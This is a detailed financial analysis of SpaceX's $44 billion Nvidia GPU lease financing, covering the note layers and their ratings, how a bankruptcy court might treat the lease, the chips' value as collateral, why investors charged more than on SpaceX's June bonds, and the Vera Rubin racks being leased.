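Master leases also commonly treat a default on one schedule as a default on all of them. If SpaceX's does, the company couldn't stop paying for a batch it no longer wanted and keep the rest. Two years into the full lease, it would owe about $25 billion, and missing a single payment of $2.8 billion could make all of it due at once.

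## How the notes behind the lease are secured and rated

Investors in the $44 billion of notes lent to the lessor, a special purpose vehicle managed by an Apollo affiliate. They will be repaid only if SpaceX pays its rent or the chips sell for enough. Even so, Moody's and KBRA, a smaller rating agency, reportedly rated the largest part of the notes above SpaceX itself. The higher rating is defensible because that part covers only about half the price of the equipment. Investors in the rest of the notes depend much more on SpaceX staying solvent.

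### The path of the money

The vehicle uses the noteholders' money and SpaceX's 15% upfront payment to buy each batch from the chip maker and the server builder. SpaceX names neither in its December filing, according to Second Order by TKN. The vehicle then passes SpaceX's rent to the noteholders, presumably after deducting small running costs.

Investors agreed to buy the notes in November 2026, but SpaceX expects the first chips in 2027, so several months will pass before the vehicle collects any rent. If investors had paid the full $44 billion at once, the vehicle would owe them about $3.6 billion of interest a year before receiving any rent. The notes exceed the financed cost by only about $400 million, which would cover less than six weeks of that interest. The simplest solution would be for investors to pay in stages as the vehicle buys each batch of chips. SpaceX could also cover the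 early interest, or the vehicle could invest the idle cash.

The vehicle is meant to protect noteholders from other parties' financial problems. If another Apollo fund failed, its creditors would have no claim on the chips SpaceX leases or the rent it pays. The separation also protects Apollo. No account of the deal mentions an Apollo guarantee, so noteholders probably couldn't require Apollo to cover their losses.

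In the February chip lease, a Valor fund would lose its money before Apollo lost any. In this deal, the notes cover nearly all of the financed cost, which leaves little room for an outside investor to take the first loss. SpaceX's 15% upfront payment absorbs the first losses, and the subordinated noteholders bear the next.

Because the vehicle owes the notes, they won't appear among SpaceX's own bonds, but calling the new borrowing simply "off balance sheet" would be misleading. secwatch.observer describes the lease as a finance lease, meaning one that amounts to a purchase. US accounting rules put such leases on the user's balance sheet once the equipment is available for use. SpaceX hasn't announced how it will record this one, but its earlier chip leases with Valor already count as debt. They stood at $13.3 billion at the end of June, up from $4.5 billion six months earlier, according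 to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### The layers of the notes

Press accounts describe the largest layer as a $25 billion investment-grade bond, due in 2032, with its principal repaid in under four years. Moody's reportedly rated it A3, and KBRA gave it the equivalent grade, A-minus. By subtraction, the other layers, which include the subordinated notes and possibly more senior notes, total about $19 billion. Reuters gives only the combined total, and no reliable public source gives the size, rating or maturity of each smaller layer.

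The notes behind the lease are easy to confuse with the $25 billion of bonds that SpaceX sold in June. The June bonds mature in 2031, 2033, 2036, 2046 and 2056, according to *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks. None matures in 2032, and SpaceX owes them directly.

In a financing with senior and subordinated notes, the vehicle normally pays interest on the senior notes first each quarter, then on the subordinated notes. Depending on the contract, it may repay principal on both at the same pace, or repay the senior notes in full before the subordinated noteholders get any principal back. If SpaceX defaults, the senior noteholders usually receive all the money that comes in until the vehicle has repaid them.

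The 2032 maturity fits the lease. If the last equipment arrives at the end of June 2027, SpaceX makes its nineteenth payment on it around the end of March 2032. It's less obvious how the vehicle could repay the principal in under four years, but there are two likely explanations.

The vehicle may repay the $25 billion bond before the other layers. SpaceX's rent on the full lease includes about $2.3 billion of principal a quarter, so eleven payments would repay the bond by early 2030. That is a little over three years after investors agreed to buy it, and well before the final deadline in 2032. Alternatively, the vehicle may repay all the layers together until 2032, and "under four years" may be an average. A dollar of principal would then be outstanding, on average, for two and a half years after delivery, or about three years after the sale.

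Investors in the $25 billion bond would much prefer to be repaid first. If they were, they would have about $6.5 billion still at risk after two years of rent, compared with about $14.5 billion if every layer were paid down at the same pace. The other noteholders would then wait longer for repayment, with older chips as collateral.

### Why the bond has a higher rating than SpaceX

Moody's rates SpaceX Baa1, one step below A3. Euronews (2026) reports that when Moody's announced that rating in June, it credited Starlink's cash flow but warned that the AI buildout would keep SpaceX spending more than it earned, with uncertain returns. SpaceX pays the rent, so the noteholders face these risks too.

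In October, before the terms were public, Cape Fear Advisors suggested that an investment-grade rating could be based on SpaceX's own credit, its contracts with computing customers, or Nvidia's credit. The terms disclosed since then point to SpaceX's own credit. SpaceX signed the lease itself, and no account of it mentions a noteholder claim on customer payments or a guarantee from Nvidia.

The lease contains a hell-or-high-water clause, which makes SpaceX's promise to pay unusually firm, according to *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026). A renter can often withhold rent if a machine breaks, but under this kind of clause SpaceX has to pay in full even if the chips are defective, its data centre has no power or it is in a dispute with the lessor. SpaceX could sue the supplier over faulty equipment but would have to keep paying rent in the meantime.

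Noteholders need this clause because they don't control the chips. They can't make Nvidia fix a fault or hurry an electricity company. Without the clause, they would bear the risks of running a data centre as well as the risk that SpaceX runs out of money. KBRA's guide to rating this kind of debt, *AI Compute Infrastructure*, puts more weight on durable cash flow than on the hardware. The clause turns uncertain computing revenue into a fixed claim on SpaceX.

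The clause removes nearly every reason SpaceX might have for not paying except a lack of money, so it can raise the notes' rating only to about SpaceX's own. It also makes SpaceX somewhat riskier for everyone else, because the company can't cut the lease payments in a bad year.

Something else must therefore explain the step up to A3. One possibility is that SpaceX would keep paying rent even if it defaulted on other debts, because it would need the chips to earn money. Another is that noteholders would lose less after a default. Moody's considers likely losses as well as the chance of default. If SpaceX has a 3% chance of defaulting while the debt is outstanding, a lender who would lose 60% of its money in a default has an expected loss of 1.8%, while one who would lose 10% has an expected loss of 0.3%.

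Investors in the $25 billion bond have good reason to expect any loss to be small. The bond covers about 49% of the $51.3 billion equipment price, its principal shrinks every quarter, and subordinated noteholders absorb losses first. Apollo's debt in the February deal covered 65% of the price and had a private investment-grade rating, which State Street links to a guarantee from SpaceX.

A rating one step above SpaceX's is a small benefit from that protection, but it is valuable to the sellers because US insurance regulators put debt rated A-minus or better in their top category, and insurers generally hold less capital against it. If SpaceX's rating fell one step below investment grade, a bond still rated one step higher would also remain investment grade.

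Companies selling notes usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. S&P rates SpaceX BBB, one step lower than Moody's does, and isn't one of the two agencies reported to have rated the bond. That doesn't show that A3 is wrong, but two favorable ratings are weaker evidence when the seller could choose who gave them. The ratings also cover only the $25 billion bond, so they don't show that the other $19 billion is equally safe.

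### If SpaceX went bankrupt

US bankruptcy law treats leases and loans very differently, and the noteholders' position would depend on which one a court thought this was.

If the bankruptcy court accepted the agreement as a genuine lease, SpaceX would have to keep it or reject it. Keeping it would mean making up any missed rent and continuing to pay in full. If SpaceX rejected it, the vehicle would take back the chips and sell or re-lease them. The vehicle could also claim the lost rent, but only as an unsecured creditor, sharing whatever was left with SpaceX's ordinary creditors. While SpaceX was deciding, it would normally have to resume rent payments from 60 days after the bankruptcy began.

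But this lease looks a lot like a loan. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states use for commercial contracts, a lease counts as a loan secured by the equipment if the user can't cancel it and can buy the equipment at the end for a nominal sum. SpaceX's lease appears to meet both conditions, since leaving early means paying off the whole balance. A court would probably treat SpaceX as the owner of the chips and the vehicle as a secured lender. The firm payment terms help noteholders while SpaceX is healthy, but they would count against them here because they make the lease more like a loan.

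If the vehicle were a secured lender, SpaceX's bankruptcy would automatically stop it from seizing the chips, and SpaceX could ask to keep using them. The court could order SpaceX to compensate the vehicle for any value the chips lost in the meantime. SpaceX could then propose a plan that split the debt in two. The part covered by the chips' current value would remain secured, and SpaceX could pay it over several years. The rest would become an unsecured claim.

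In the table below, SpaceX goes bankrupt after paying two years of rent on a $1 billion batch of chips, and it still owes $492 million. The chips have lost 40% of their value each year and are worth $360 million. Unsecured creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar.

| Outcome | Who has the chips | What noteholders recover |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX keeps a genuine lease | SpaceX | $492 million plus interest, on schedule |
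| SpaceX rejects a genuine lease | The vehicle, which sells them | About $413 million, less selling costs |
| The court finds a loan and SpaceX keeps the chips | SpaceX | About $413 million, most of it possibly over several years |

If the chips had lost only 20% a year, they would be worth $640 million and noteholders could expect full repayment in all three cases. The difference between a lease and a loan matters most when chip prices have fallen sharply, because a loan would let SpaceX keep the equipment without paying the full debt.

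The ranking of the layers then determines who bears the loss. If the $25 billion bond ranks ahead of all the other notes, and the vehicle has repaid every layer at the same pace, bondholders are owed about $280 million of the $492 million and receive all of it. The other noteholders are owed $212 million and share the remaining $133 million, so they lose more than a third of what they are owed.

The noteholders would compete for SpaceX's other assets mainly with the investors who bought its June bonds, which appear to be unsecured. Those bonds and the Valor leases make up nearly all of the $38.4 billion of debt that Cape Fear Advisors finds in SpaceX's June accounts. If every batch of chips had lost 40% of its value each year, the vehicle's unsecured claim after two years would be about $6.8 billion. Noteholders would then share the value of Starlink and the rocket business with creditors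 owed at least $25 billion, unless SpaceX had repaid some of its bonds by then.

In a slump, SpaceX could offer to keep the chips at a lower rent instead of rejecting the lease. The vehicle might accept because it would otherwise have to sell a huge number of chips when few buyers wanted them. SpaceX might also argue that each schedule was a separate lease, so that it could keep the best batches of chips and reject the others. Lessors usually write master leases to prevent this.

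### What the chips are worth as security

The table below compares the debt on a $1 billion batch of equipment with the equipment's value. It shows the total owed and the $25 billion bond's share under each possible order of repayment. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Years after delivery | Total owed | Bond's share, all layers repaid together | Bond's share, repaid first | Chips losing 20% a year | Chips losing 40% a year |
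|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 483 | 483 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 671 | 381 | 304 | 800 | 600 |
| 2 | 492 | 280 | 125 | 640 | 360 |
| 3 | 313 | 178 | 0 | 512 | 216 |
| 4 | 134 | 76 | 0 | 410 | 130 |

If the chips lose 20% of their value a year, they are always worth enough to cover the whole debt. At 40%, they fall short within the first year, and the shortfall is greatest, at $132 million, after about two years. By the fourth year the shortfall has nearly disappeared because SpaceX has repaid so much. At that rate, a default in 2029 would be more dangerous for noteholders than one in 2031, even though the chips would be newer.

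The chips cover the bond's share throughout at both rates. Even if the vehicle repays all the layers together, the chips would have to lose about 44% of their value a year before they failed to cover the bond, compared with about 30% for the notes as a whole. This gap is the best argument for rating the bond higher than SpaceX.

These values assume an orderly sale. A lender selling thousands of racks at once might have to accept 25% less. At that discount, chips that had lost 20% of their value after one year would sell for only $600 million, less than the $671 million of debt, so noteholders could lose money even with the slower decline. The price of a batch also includes related equipment, some of which may be worth little to anyone with a different data centre.

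There is little public evidence of what used AI chips sell for in bulk, and none yet for the Vera Rubin generation. SpaceX is reportedly getting these chips in the NVL72, a rack-sized computer with 72 chip packages. Prices for older chips would be only a rough guide, because they depend on how scarce new chips are at the time. A three-year-old chip can still have plenty of customers during a shortage, but that is weak evidence of its price in a slump.

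Accounting estimates of how long equipment will last are sometimes used as a substitute. CoreWeave lengthened its estimate from five years to six in 2023, citing better hardware, software and data centre design, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Spreading the cost evenly over six years would value our batch at $667 million after two years, comfortably above the debt. But the estimate reflects how long CoreWeave expects to use its equipment, and a chip that earns money for six years can still be hard to sell after three. A longer estimate also raises CoreWeave's reported profits in the early years.

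Lenders' terms are more informative because lenders have money at stake. In August, lenders agreed to finance 70% of the cost of GPUs for CoreWeave, with repayment over about four and a half years and a guarantee from CoreWeave. If the repayments are equal, those chips could lose about 37% of their value each year and still cover the loan. SpaceX's noteholders accepted terms under which the chips could lose only about 30% a year. They presumably accepted this thinner cushion because they trusted SpaceX more than CoreWeave to pay, not because they expected its chips to hold their value better.

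Selling the chips would also be harder than the table implies. They will be in data centres that SpaceX chooses, and the lease doesn't cover the buildings or the power supply. A buyer would need somewhere else to run them, or SpaceX's permission to leave them where they were. KBRA (2026) lists re-leasing, resale value and how easily another operator could take over among the main considerations for this kind of debt. An operator with spare power could pay a good price for the racks, but spare power is scarce when AI demand is strong, and few operators would want more chips when demand is weak.

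### Could SpaceX launch the chips into orbit?

Morales reports that lenders also worried SpaceX might send the chips into space, where they could not repossess and sell them if SpaceX defaulted.

Unlike most borrowers, SpaceX owns rockets and wants to build data centres in space. Musk thinks space could be the cheapest place for computing in as little as three years, according to the deal summary published by State Street. SpaceX will still be paying rent on these chips at that point.

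Launching chips into orbit would endanger noteholders mainly if SpaceX then went bankrupt. While SpaceX was solvent, the hell-or-high-water clause would require it to keep paying even if the rocket exploded, and equipment leases usually make the user pay off the balance on anything it destroys. In a bankruptcy, the financing vehicle couldn't reach the chips in orbit, so its claim for them would be worth about as much as an unsecured one. If a tenth of the equipment were in orbit after two years, and chips had lost 20% of their value a year, noteholders would be missing collateral worth about $3.3 billion.

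SpaceX is unlikely to launch many of these chips into space. Engineers would have to rebuild racks designed for liquid-cooled buildings so that they could survive a launch and shed heat in a vacuum. It would also make little sense to pay to launch two- or three-year-old chips when the same rocket could carry new ones. It was still reasonable for lenders to ask for a ban, because it would hardly restrict SpaceX if it had no plans to launch the chips.

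When Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced the notes, they said the chips were for SpaceX's "terrestrial compute buildout", Reuters reports. That describes the current plan but doesn't stop SpaceX from moving the chips later. Two days after the announcement, Morales reported that the lease might lack a written guarantee to keep them on Earth. SpaceX signed the final contract on 1 December, so the lawyers had time to add one, but it is unclear whether they did.

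## What investors charged and why

Investors charged about 8.26% a year on the largest part of the notes in November 2026, compared with the 5.35% SpaceX had paid in June to borrow for a similar length of time. Nearly two-thirds of the increase reflects a fall in the price of all SpaceX's debt over those five months. The rest applies only to the notes and is harder to explain, because they had a higher credit rating than SpaceX's own bonds.

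### The June bond sale

SpaceX sold its first investment-grade bonds in June, the same month as its stock listing, mainly to repay a $20 billion bridge loan. This short-term loan, meant to last until SpaceX arranged longer-term finance, had replaced high-interest junk debt inherited from X and xAI (Stanciuc, *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*, 2026). Repaying it would leave only about $5 billion of new money from the sale. The loan wasn't due until September 2027 (The Business Times, *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion*, 2026), so SpaceX was under little pressure to sell at a bad moment.

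Investors placed about $89 billion of orders for what became a $25 billion sale. The banks used that demand to lower the price. On the bonds due in 2056, they cut the proposed spread by about a quarter of a percentage point, to 1.75 points above US government bonds. Davis Polk gives the final terms:

| Due | Amount | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7 billion | 5.350% |
| 2033 | $6 billion | 5.650% |
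| 2036 | $6 billion | 5.875% |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% |

The average rate is about 5.86%, which costs SpaceX nearly $1.5 billion a year.

Order totals like this one exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to order more than they want. The bonds' prices fell sharply once trading began, and some buyers lost money, according to Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights. By November the 2031 bonds reportedly yielded about 7.2%. At that yield, a bond that cost $1,000 in June would have sold for about $930.

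### How SpaceX's credit weakened

SpaceX's shares fell again, by 2.55%, on 7 October, the day after the first report of the $40 billion borrowing. The price of its credit default swaps reached a record the same day, according to *SpaceX* (2026), published on the German site FinanzNachrichten.de. A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. An investor might pay $250,000 a year to insure $10 million of bonds, and the seller would cover the loss if the company defaulted.

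Existing bondholders had good reason to worry about the report, because SpaceX was about to take on large new fixed payments and the chips it bought would be collateral for other lenders. The 2.55% fall in the shares is harder to interpret. A fall of that size is ordinary for a young technology stock, and *SpaceX Nvidia Chip Deal* (Holloway, 2026) notes that none of the four parties to the reported deal had confirmed it. But at the $1.8 trillion listing value, the fall would be about $46 billion, more than SpaceX wanted to borrow.

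On 22 October, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) put SpaceX's likely cost at about 8.3% on the lowest-rated portion of the new debt and about 7.75% on a safer portion. Four days later, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) put the most expensive portion at up to 8.75%. The premium in the title comes from comparing that rate with the 6.65% on SpaceX's most expensive June bond.

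That comparison probably understates the change. The 6.65% bond lasts thirty years, and companies usually pay more to borrow for that long. The 2031 bonds are a closer match for the five-year lease, and they started at 5.35%. But the rates also include what the government pays to borrow, so calling the whole increase a premium for "AI fears" goes too far.

SpaceX's swaps reached another record in early November, when fears of tighter AI regulation returned and corporate debt fell more widely. A CoreWeave bond yielded more than 17%, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *在科技股引发的信贷下滑中，SpaceX违约风险创历史新高* (2026). In the same report, market observers warned that a sweeping Democratic victory could bring more scrutiny of Musk and obstruct an expected merger between SpaceX and Tesla.

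Credit default swap prices for both SpaceX and Oracle, the software and cloud company, had reached record highs by 28 November, according to *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record Highs* (Duprey, 2026). The record means less for SpaceX, whose swaps probably have only a few months of meaningful price history because it first sold bonds in June. Oracle has been borrowing from bond investors for decades.

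### What it means to trade like junk

Duprey's headline also describes the two companies' debt as priced "like junk". Investors wanted about as much extra interest from SpaceX as they normally want from a company with a junk rating, although agencies still rated SpaceX investment grade.

The yields below are from around the time of the November sale, except CoreWeave's, which is from two weeks earlier. Most come from *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The yield on SpaceX's 2031 bonds comes from other press reports and is less certain.

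| Debt | Rating | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Average US investment-grade bond | Investment grade | About 5.95% |
| SpaceX bonds due 2031 | Baa1 from Moody's, BBB from S&P | About 7.2% |
| Notes behind the lease, due 2031 | A2 | 7.666% |
| Notes behind the lease, largest part | A3 | 8.259% |
| A CoreWeave bond | Junk | Over 17% |

The A2 notes yielded 2.9 percentage points more than US government debt of similar length, so that debt was yielding about 4.8%. SpaceX's 2031 bonds therefore yielded about 2.4 points more than government debt. In the calmer months of 2025, companies with BBB ratings typically paid about one point more than the government, and those just below investment grade paid a little under two. By that standard, SpaceX's bonds did trade like junk. But investors were charging many companies more by November 2026, so SpaceX would look somewhat better beside junk bonds sold the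 same week. Junk bonds also vary widely in risk, as CoreWeave's yield shows, and SpaceX's were near the safest end.

Investors could also have demanded a junk-like price without expecting SpaceX to default. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a spread of 2.4 points would exactly cover their losses if SpaceX had a 4% chance of defaulting each year, or about 18% over five years. Historically, about 2% of companies with ratings like SpaceX's have defaulted within five years. Investors may have thought SpaceX was much riskier than its rating implied, but most of such a gap is usually payment for uncertainty and for the difficulty of selling in a bad market. Banks can also push up swap prices by buying protection against loans they have made, even if they think the borrower is sound.

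SpaceX's rating affects who may own its bonds. An insurer that can hold only investment-grade debt didn't have to sell when the yield rose to 7.2%, but it might have to if the agencies downgraded SpaceX to junk, which would push the price down further. Unless that happens, trading like junk mainly raises the cost of new borrowing.

### The November sale

The lessor, Saturn Funding Trust, sold $32 billion of bonds in three parts on Thursday 19 November, 财联社 reports. Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced the full $44 billion the next day. The smaller total allows a more detailed breakdown of the debt:

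| Part | Amount | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| A2 notes due 2031 | $4.37 billion | 7.666% |
| A3 notes | About $25.2 billion | 8.259% |
| Third part of the bond sale | About $2.4 billion | Unknown |
| Remainder | About $12 billion | Unknown |

财联社 also reports that the package includes a syndicated loan, which several lenders share, so banks probably stayed in the deal after all. The remainder is close to the $10 billion of bank loans that SpaceX was seeking in early October, although private investors may have taken some of it. Apollo and Goldman Sachs called the whole $44 billion notes, but the loan is probably part of that amount, because the vehicle needs only $43.6 billion.

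SpaceX pays an average of about 8.28% on the lease. If the lessor passes on its borrowing costs without a markup, the roughly $14 billion borrowed at unknown rates must average about 8.5%, which is consistent with Hoffman's report of a top rate of 8.75%. If the lessor adds a fee to the rate, lenders receive less.

The A3 notes' yield works out to about 3.5 percentage points above that of government debt, in line with the 3.45 points in press reports. It was very close to the 8.3% that DiMauro and Hoffman reported four weeks earlier. The A2 notes' yield was slightly below the 7.75% they reported for the safer piece. Large investors had probably settled most of the price in October. The sale still went ahead at about that price after credit markets slid in early November, which counts in the deal's favor.

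In November, the sellers responded to extra demand by selling more notes, whereas in June SpaceX's banks had responded by lowering the rate. This difference alone does not show which sale had stronger demand, because an investor willing to lend at 8.3% may refuse at 7.3%, and the announcement of the November sale did not give the total orders.

Pimco reportedly committed $4 billion, about 9% of the total, alongside the anchor buyers BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and KKR, although Reuters doesn't list Pimco as an anchor buyer. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's commitment is a less independent endorsement than the others because its parent company led the sale. The purchase still carries some weight because the firm's managers have a duty to their clients.

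### Why the higher-rated notes paid more

The A2 notes are the best comparison with SpaceX's June bonds because they mature in 2031, the same year as the shortest of those bonds. A2 is two steps above SpaceX's own rating on Moody's scale, yet the notes yielded almost half a percentage point more than the bonds. The A3 notes yielded about 0.6 points more than the A2 notes. The notes also repay principal throughout their life, which should make them safer and lower their yields compared with bonds that repay everything at the end.

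Doubts about the chips explain only part of the puzzle, even though investment-grade buyers have little experience with GPU debt. If the chips turned out to be worthless, the vehicle would still have SpaceX's promise to pay, and in a bankruptcy it would have an unsecured claim alongside the June bondholders. Noteholders should then want about the same 7.2% as those bondholders, because a lender with worthless collateral is no worse off than one with none.

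Doubts about the rating do not fully explain what investors charged either. An investor who thought Moody's had been too generous might treat the A3 notes as no safer than SpaceX itself, but that would justify only about 7.2%. To charge more, investors must have found the notes less attractive than SpaceX's bonds, perhaps because they feared a court would delay or reduce the vehicle's claim. Lawyers could argue for months over whether the contract was a lease or a loan, while the June bondholders have a simpler claim.

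The debt structure could explain the gap between the A2 and A3 notes. If the A2 notes rank first, the A3 notes bear losses before they do. The $12 billion remainder matters even more, because if it is mostly a loan that ranks equally with the A3 notes, the debt ranking level with or ahead of them could reach about $42 billion, or 81% of the equipment's price. The A3 notes would then have much less protection than their own size suggests. If the vehicle repaid all of this debt at the same pace, the chips would stop covering it if they lost more than about 31% of their value a year. If the A3 notes ranked ahead of all the other debt, the limit would be 44%. The ranking is speculative, but buyers could read the contract and might have priced it in.

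The amount borrowed is probably the best explanation for why all the notes paid more than SpaceX's bonds. SpaceX and the special purpose vehicle together raised $69 billion in five months, and most funds limit how much they lend to one company. The vehicle is legally a different borrower, but a careful fund manager would count the two together because SpaceX pays for both. A $10 billion fund that can put no more than 1% of its money into any borrower, and already holds $60 million of SpaceX's June bonds, would then have room for only $40 million of the notes.

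An obvious objection to this argument is that funds should sell their SpaceX bonds, which yield 7.2%, and buy the notes, which yield 8.26%, until the two yields are about equal. That may happen slowly. But the 7.2% reflects relatively small trades in existing bonds, and the sellers had to place $32 billion of new notes in a day. SpaceX would surely have had to offer more than 7.2% on another $32 billion of its own bonds, though nobody knows how much more.

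Hebert's account in 财联社 supports this view. CreditSights' clients were suspicious of the new deal because of their losses on the June bonds, and Hebert describes the high spread as a way to attract more traditional investors. The sellers couldn't rely only on private credit firms that already liked this type of debt, so they had to offer a yield high enough to win over the most reluctant buyers they needed. Everyone else received the same yield.

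Investors also charge more because the notes are unfamiliar. An analyst can compare the June bonds with those of any other large company, but evaluating the notes requires reading a lease, a ranking of creditors and a forecast of chip prices. That extra work is worthwhile only for a higher return. If unfamiliarity is an important part of the cost, interest rates on later deals should fall as investors get used to the format. If similar borrowers are still paying an extra percentage point in two years, doubts about the chips or the structure would be a better explanation.

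Difficulty of resale is a less persuasive explanation for what investors charged, at least on the A3 notes. They are a single issue more than three times as large as the biggest June bond, which normally makes trading easier. The June bonds are not fully open to the public either, since SpaceX sold them under rules that limit US resale mostly to large institutions. The A3 notes could still be harder to sell in a crisis, when fewer investors would be willing to study them. Resale difficulty is a better explanation for the smaller and more private parts of the deal.

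Buyers also had to consider the debt still to come. Scott Goodwin, a co-founder of the hedge fund Diameter Capital Partners, expects companies to need about $1.5 trillion to buy AI chips. Nvidia's financing platforms, whose partners include BlackRock and KKR (Apollo, 2026), will add to the supply of debt. An investor who expects many similar deals has little reason to accept a low yield on the first large one. Barclays expects a growing share of AI borrowing to shift from companies' ordinary bonds to shorter debt backed by chips and data centres. That shift would put more pressure on the price of the notes than on the price of SpaceX's June bonds.

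The fall in the June bonds' price has a smaller effect. A buyer who pays $930 still has a $1,000 claim if SpaceX defaults, so the same recovery is a larger share of the money invested. If the yearly chance of default is 3% and creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, this is worth about a tenth of a percentage point, a small part of the gap.

The evidence suggests that SpaceX paid the extra half-point on the safest notes mainly because the deal was large, unfamiliar and aimed at investors who had just lost money. The further 0.6 points on the A3 notes probably has more to do with their weaker claim on the chips, although the A3 sale was also nearly six times as large.

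### Why SpaceX accepted the price

Each percentage point of interest costs SpaceX about $1.1 billion over the life of the full lease. Borrowing at 8.28% therefore costs about $1.2 billion more than borrowing at 7.2%, and about $3.2 billion more than borrowing at June's rate of 5.35%.

SpaceX almost certainly couldn't have sold $44 billion of ordinary bonds at 7.2%, so the $1.2 billion doesn't look wasteful. It had already sold $25 billion of bonds that year, and other large AI companies were borrowing heavily in the same market. A new sale big enough to pay for the chips would have pushed up the yield, perhaps by a full percentage point, and might have shut SpaceX out of the bond market for a while.

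The lease also let SpaceX reach investors who prefer secured debt, without pledging Starlink or the rockets as collateral. Cailian Press (财联社) says the structure would also keep the borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and protect its credit rating. That motive is less convincing, because the lease will probably appear on the balance sheet anyway, and rating agencies can count the payments even if it doesn't.

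### The case for buying and the case against

The main attraction for buyers was the yield on the A3 notes, which was 2.3 percentage points higher than the average investment-grade bond's. An investor could be quite pessimistic about SpaceX and still like the notes at that price. If noteholders would lose 30% of their money in a default, SpaceX's yearly chance of default would have to be nearly 8 points higher than the average investment-grade company's to cancel out the extra yield. If they would lose 60%, it would have to be almost 4 points higher.

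Jamshid Ehsani, an Apollo partner, emphasizes the collateral and the firm's focus on "downside protection", according to IT之家's *阿波罗与高盛完成440亿美元SpaceX GPU融资定价* (2026). Ehsani was selling the notes, so his praise is unsurprising. But Apollo says it also invests its own capital as part of this business, and a seller who keeps some of the debt has more reason to get the terms right. Knowing how much Apollo kept would help outsiders judge his claims. Goodwin sees chip debt as a new asset class, which suggests specialists could earn good returns by learning it before others do.

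Sceptics pointed to the fall in bond prices after June. Investors had lent to a famous company with an investment-grade rating, and the bonds lost about 7% of their value within months. Hebert's clients doubted that the next deal would go better. Even an investor who thinks SpaceX is very unlikely to default might refuse the notes, because their price will fall if fears about AI grow, and a fund that needs cash would then have to sell at a loss.

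The buyers seem to have the better argument if they can hold the notes until repayment. They get some principal back every quarter once deliveries begin, and the extra yield would offset sizable losses. The argument is weaker for a fund whose own investors can withdraw their money at short notice, and for anyone who already owns a lot of AI debt, because a single slump could damage all of it.

### Who ends up with the risk

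The anchor buyers mostly invest other people's money, so pension funds, insurers and individual savers will bear much of the loss if the notes aren't repaid in full. BlackRock can collect its fees either way, although a large loss would make it harder to keep clients.

The A3 rating saves insurers capital, and they can also hold notes that are hard to sell because they collect premiums years before they pay claims or pensions. Apollo owns Athene, one of the largest American sellers of annuities, which turn savings into retirement income. In a July Bloomberg article, Benitez (2026) quotes Ehsani on Apollo's "permanent capital from our insurance ecosystem" and reports concern that risk is building up inside insurers. The article predates this deal, and Apollo hasn't disclosed whether Athene bought any of the notes. It would be surprising if Athene had bought none. KKR also owns an annuity company,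 Global Atlantic, which could be among the accounts KKR advises.

Apollo arranges loans, earns fees from them and manages the money of its insurer, Athene, which may buy them. This gives Athene access to debt that other insurers might never see, but Apollo could be tempted to place a weak deal with Athene when outsiders don't want it. That seems less likely here because several competing firms also bought the notes and demand exceeded supply.

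One deal is unlikely to threaten a large insurer. If an insurer with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital to absorb losses held $1 billion of the notes and lost 30%, it would lose $300 million, or about 4% of its capital. But if it had $10 billion spread over many AI loans and lost 30% on all of them, it would lose $3 billion, more than a third of its capital. The insurer's shareholders would bear losses before people with annuities, whom state guarantee schemes would protect up to a limit. The concern that Benitez reports therefore applies more to the total AI debt that insurers own than to SpaceX's notes alone.

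Some chip debt can also reach ordinary investors. State Street published its summary of SpaceX's February chip lease for an exchange-traded fund, whose shares people can buy and sell like stocks. The fund's investors could own a small part of that debt without knowing it, and the new notes could end up in similar funds.

No trading prices for the notes were public by early December, so it isn't clear whether their first buyers have made or lost money. The record price of SpaceX's swaps on 28 November is a bad sign, but the swaps cover SpaceX's own debt, and the notes have separate collateral. If investors demanded a yield one percentage point higher on the A3 notes, their price would fall by about 2.5%, a loss of roughly $600 million across the issue. The same change would cut the price of SpaceX's thirty-year bonds by more than 10%. A moderate rise in yields would hurt noteholders less than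 the June buyers because noteholders get their money back much sooner.

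## The chips, the data centres and the power they need

The lease would probably pay for between 300,000 and 460,000 of Nvidia's newest AI chips. They would draw roughly as much power as all the computing capacity SpaceX added in the year to September 2026. These are estimates, because SpaceX's filing gives no chip count. It doesn't name the data centres either, but the company's existing sites around Memphis are the most likely destination for the first deliveries. SpaceX seems likely to have more trouble finding enough electricity than getting the chips.

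### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

SpaceX's December filing refers to GPU pods and related equipment. A pod is a group of racks wired together, and Nvidia's standard block has eight racks. The racks here are reportedly Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72.

Each rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that send work to the GPUs. The server maker Supermicro began shipping the racks in September. It builds each one from 18 trays, each holding four GPUs and two CPUs, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). Fast links join all 72 GPUs, so a model too big for one chip can run across the whole rack.

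Published chip counts can differ by a factor of two because each GPU package contains two large pieces of silicon, which can be counted separately. Nvidia counted them that way when it planned to call the same rack the NVL144. The estimates below count packages.

The previous generation is called Blackwell, and Nvidia sold it in racks named GB200 NVL72 and, later, GB300 NVL72. The published gains over those racks vary enormously:

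| What improves | Gain | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 3.5 times | Blackwell | Bernstein, from specifications |
| GPUs needed to train a very large model in a month | One-quarter as many | GB200 | Nvidia projection |
| Text generated per megawatt | Up to 10 times | GB200 | Nvidia, one open model |
| Coding agents' output per megawatt | Up to 30 times | GB300 | Nvidia measurement, August 2026 |

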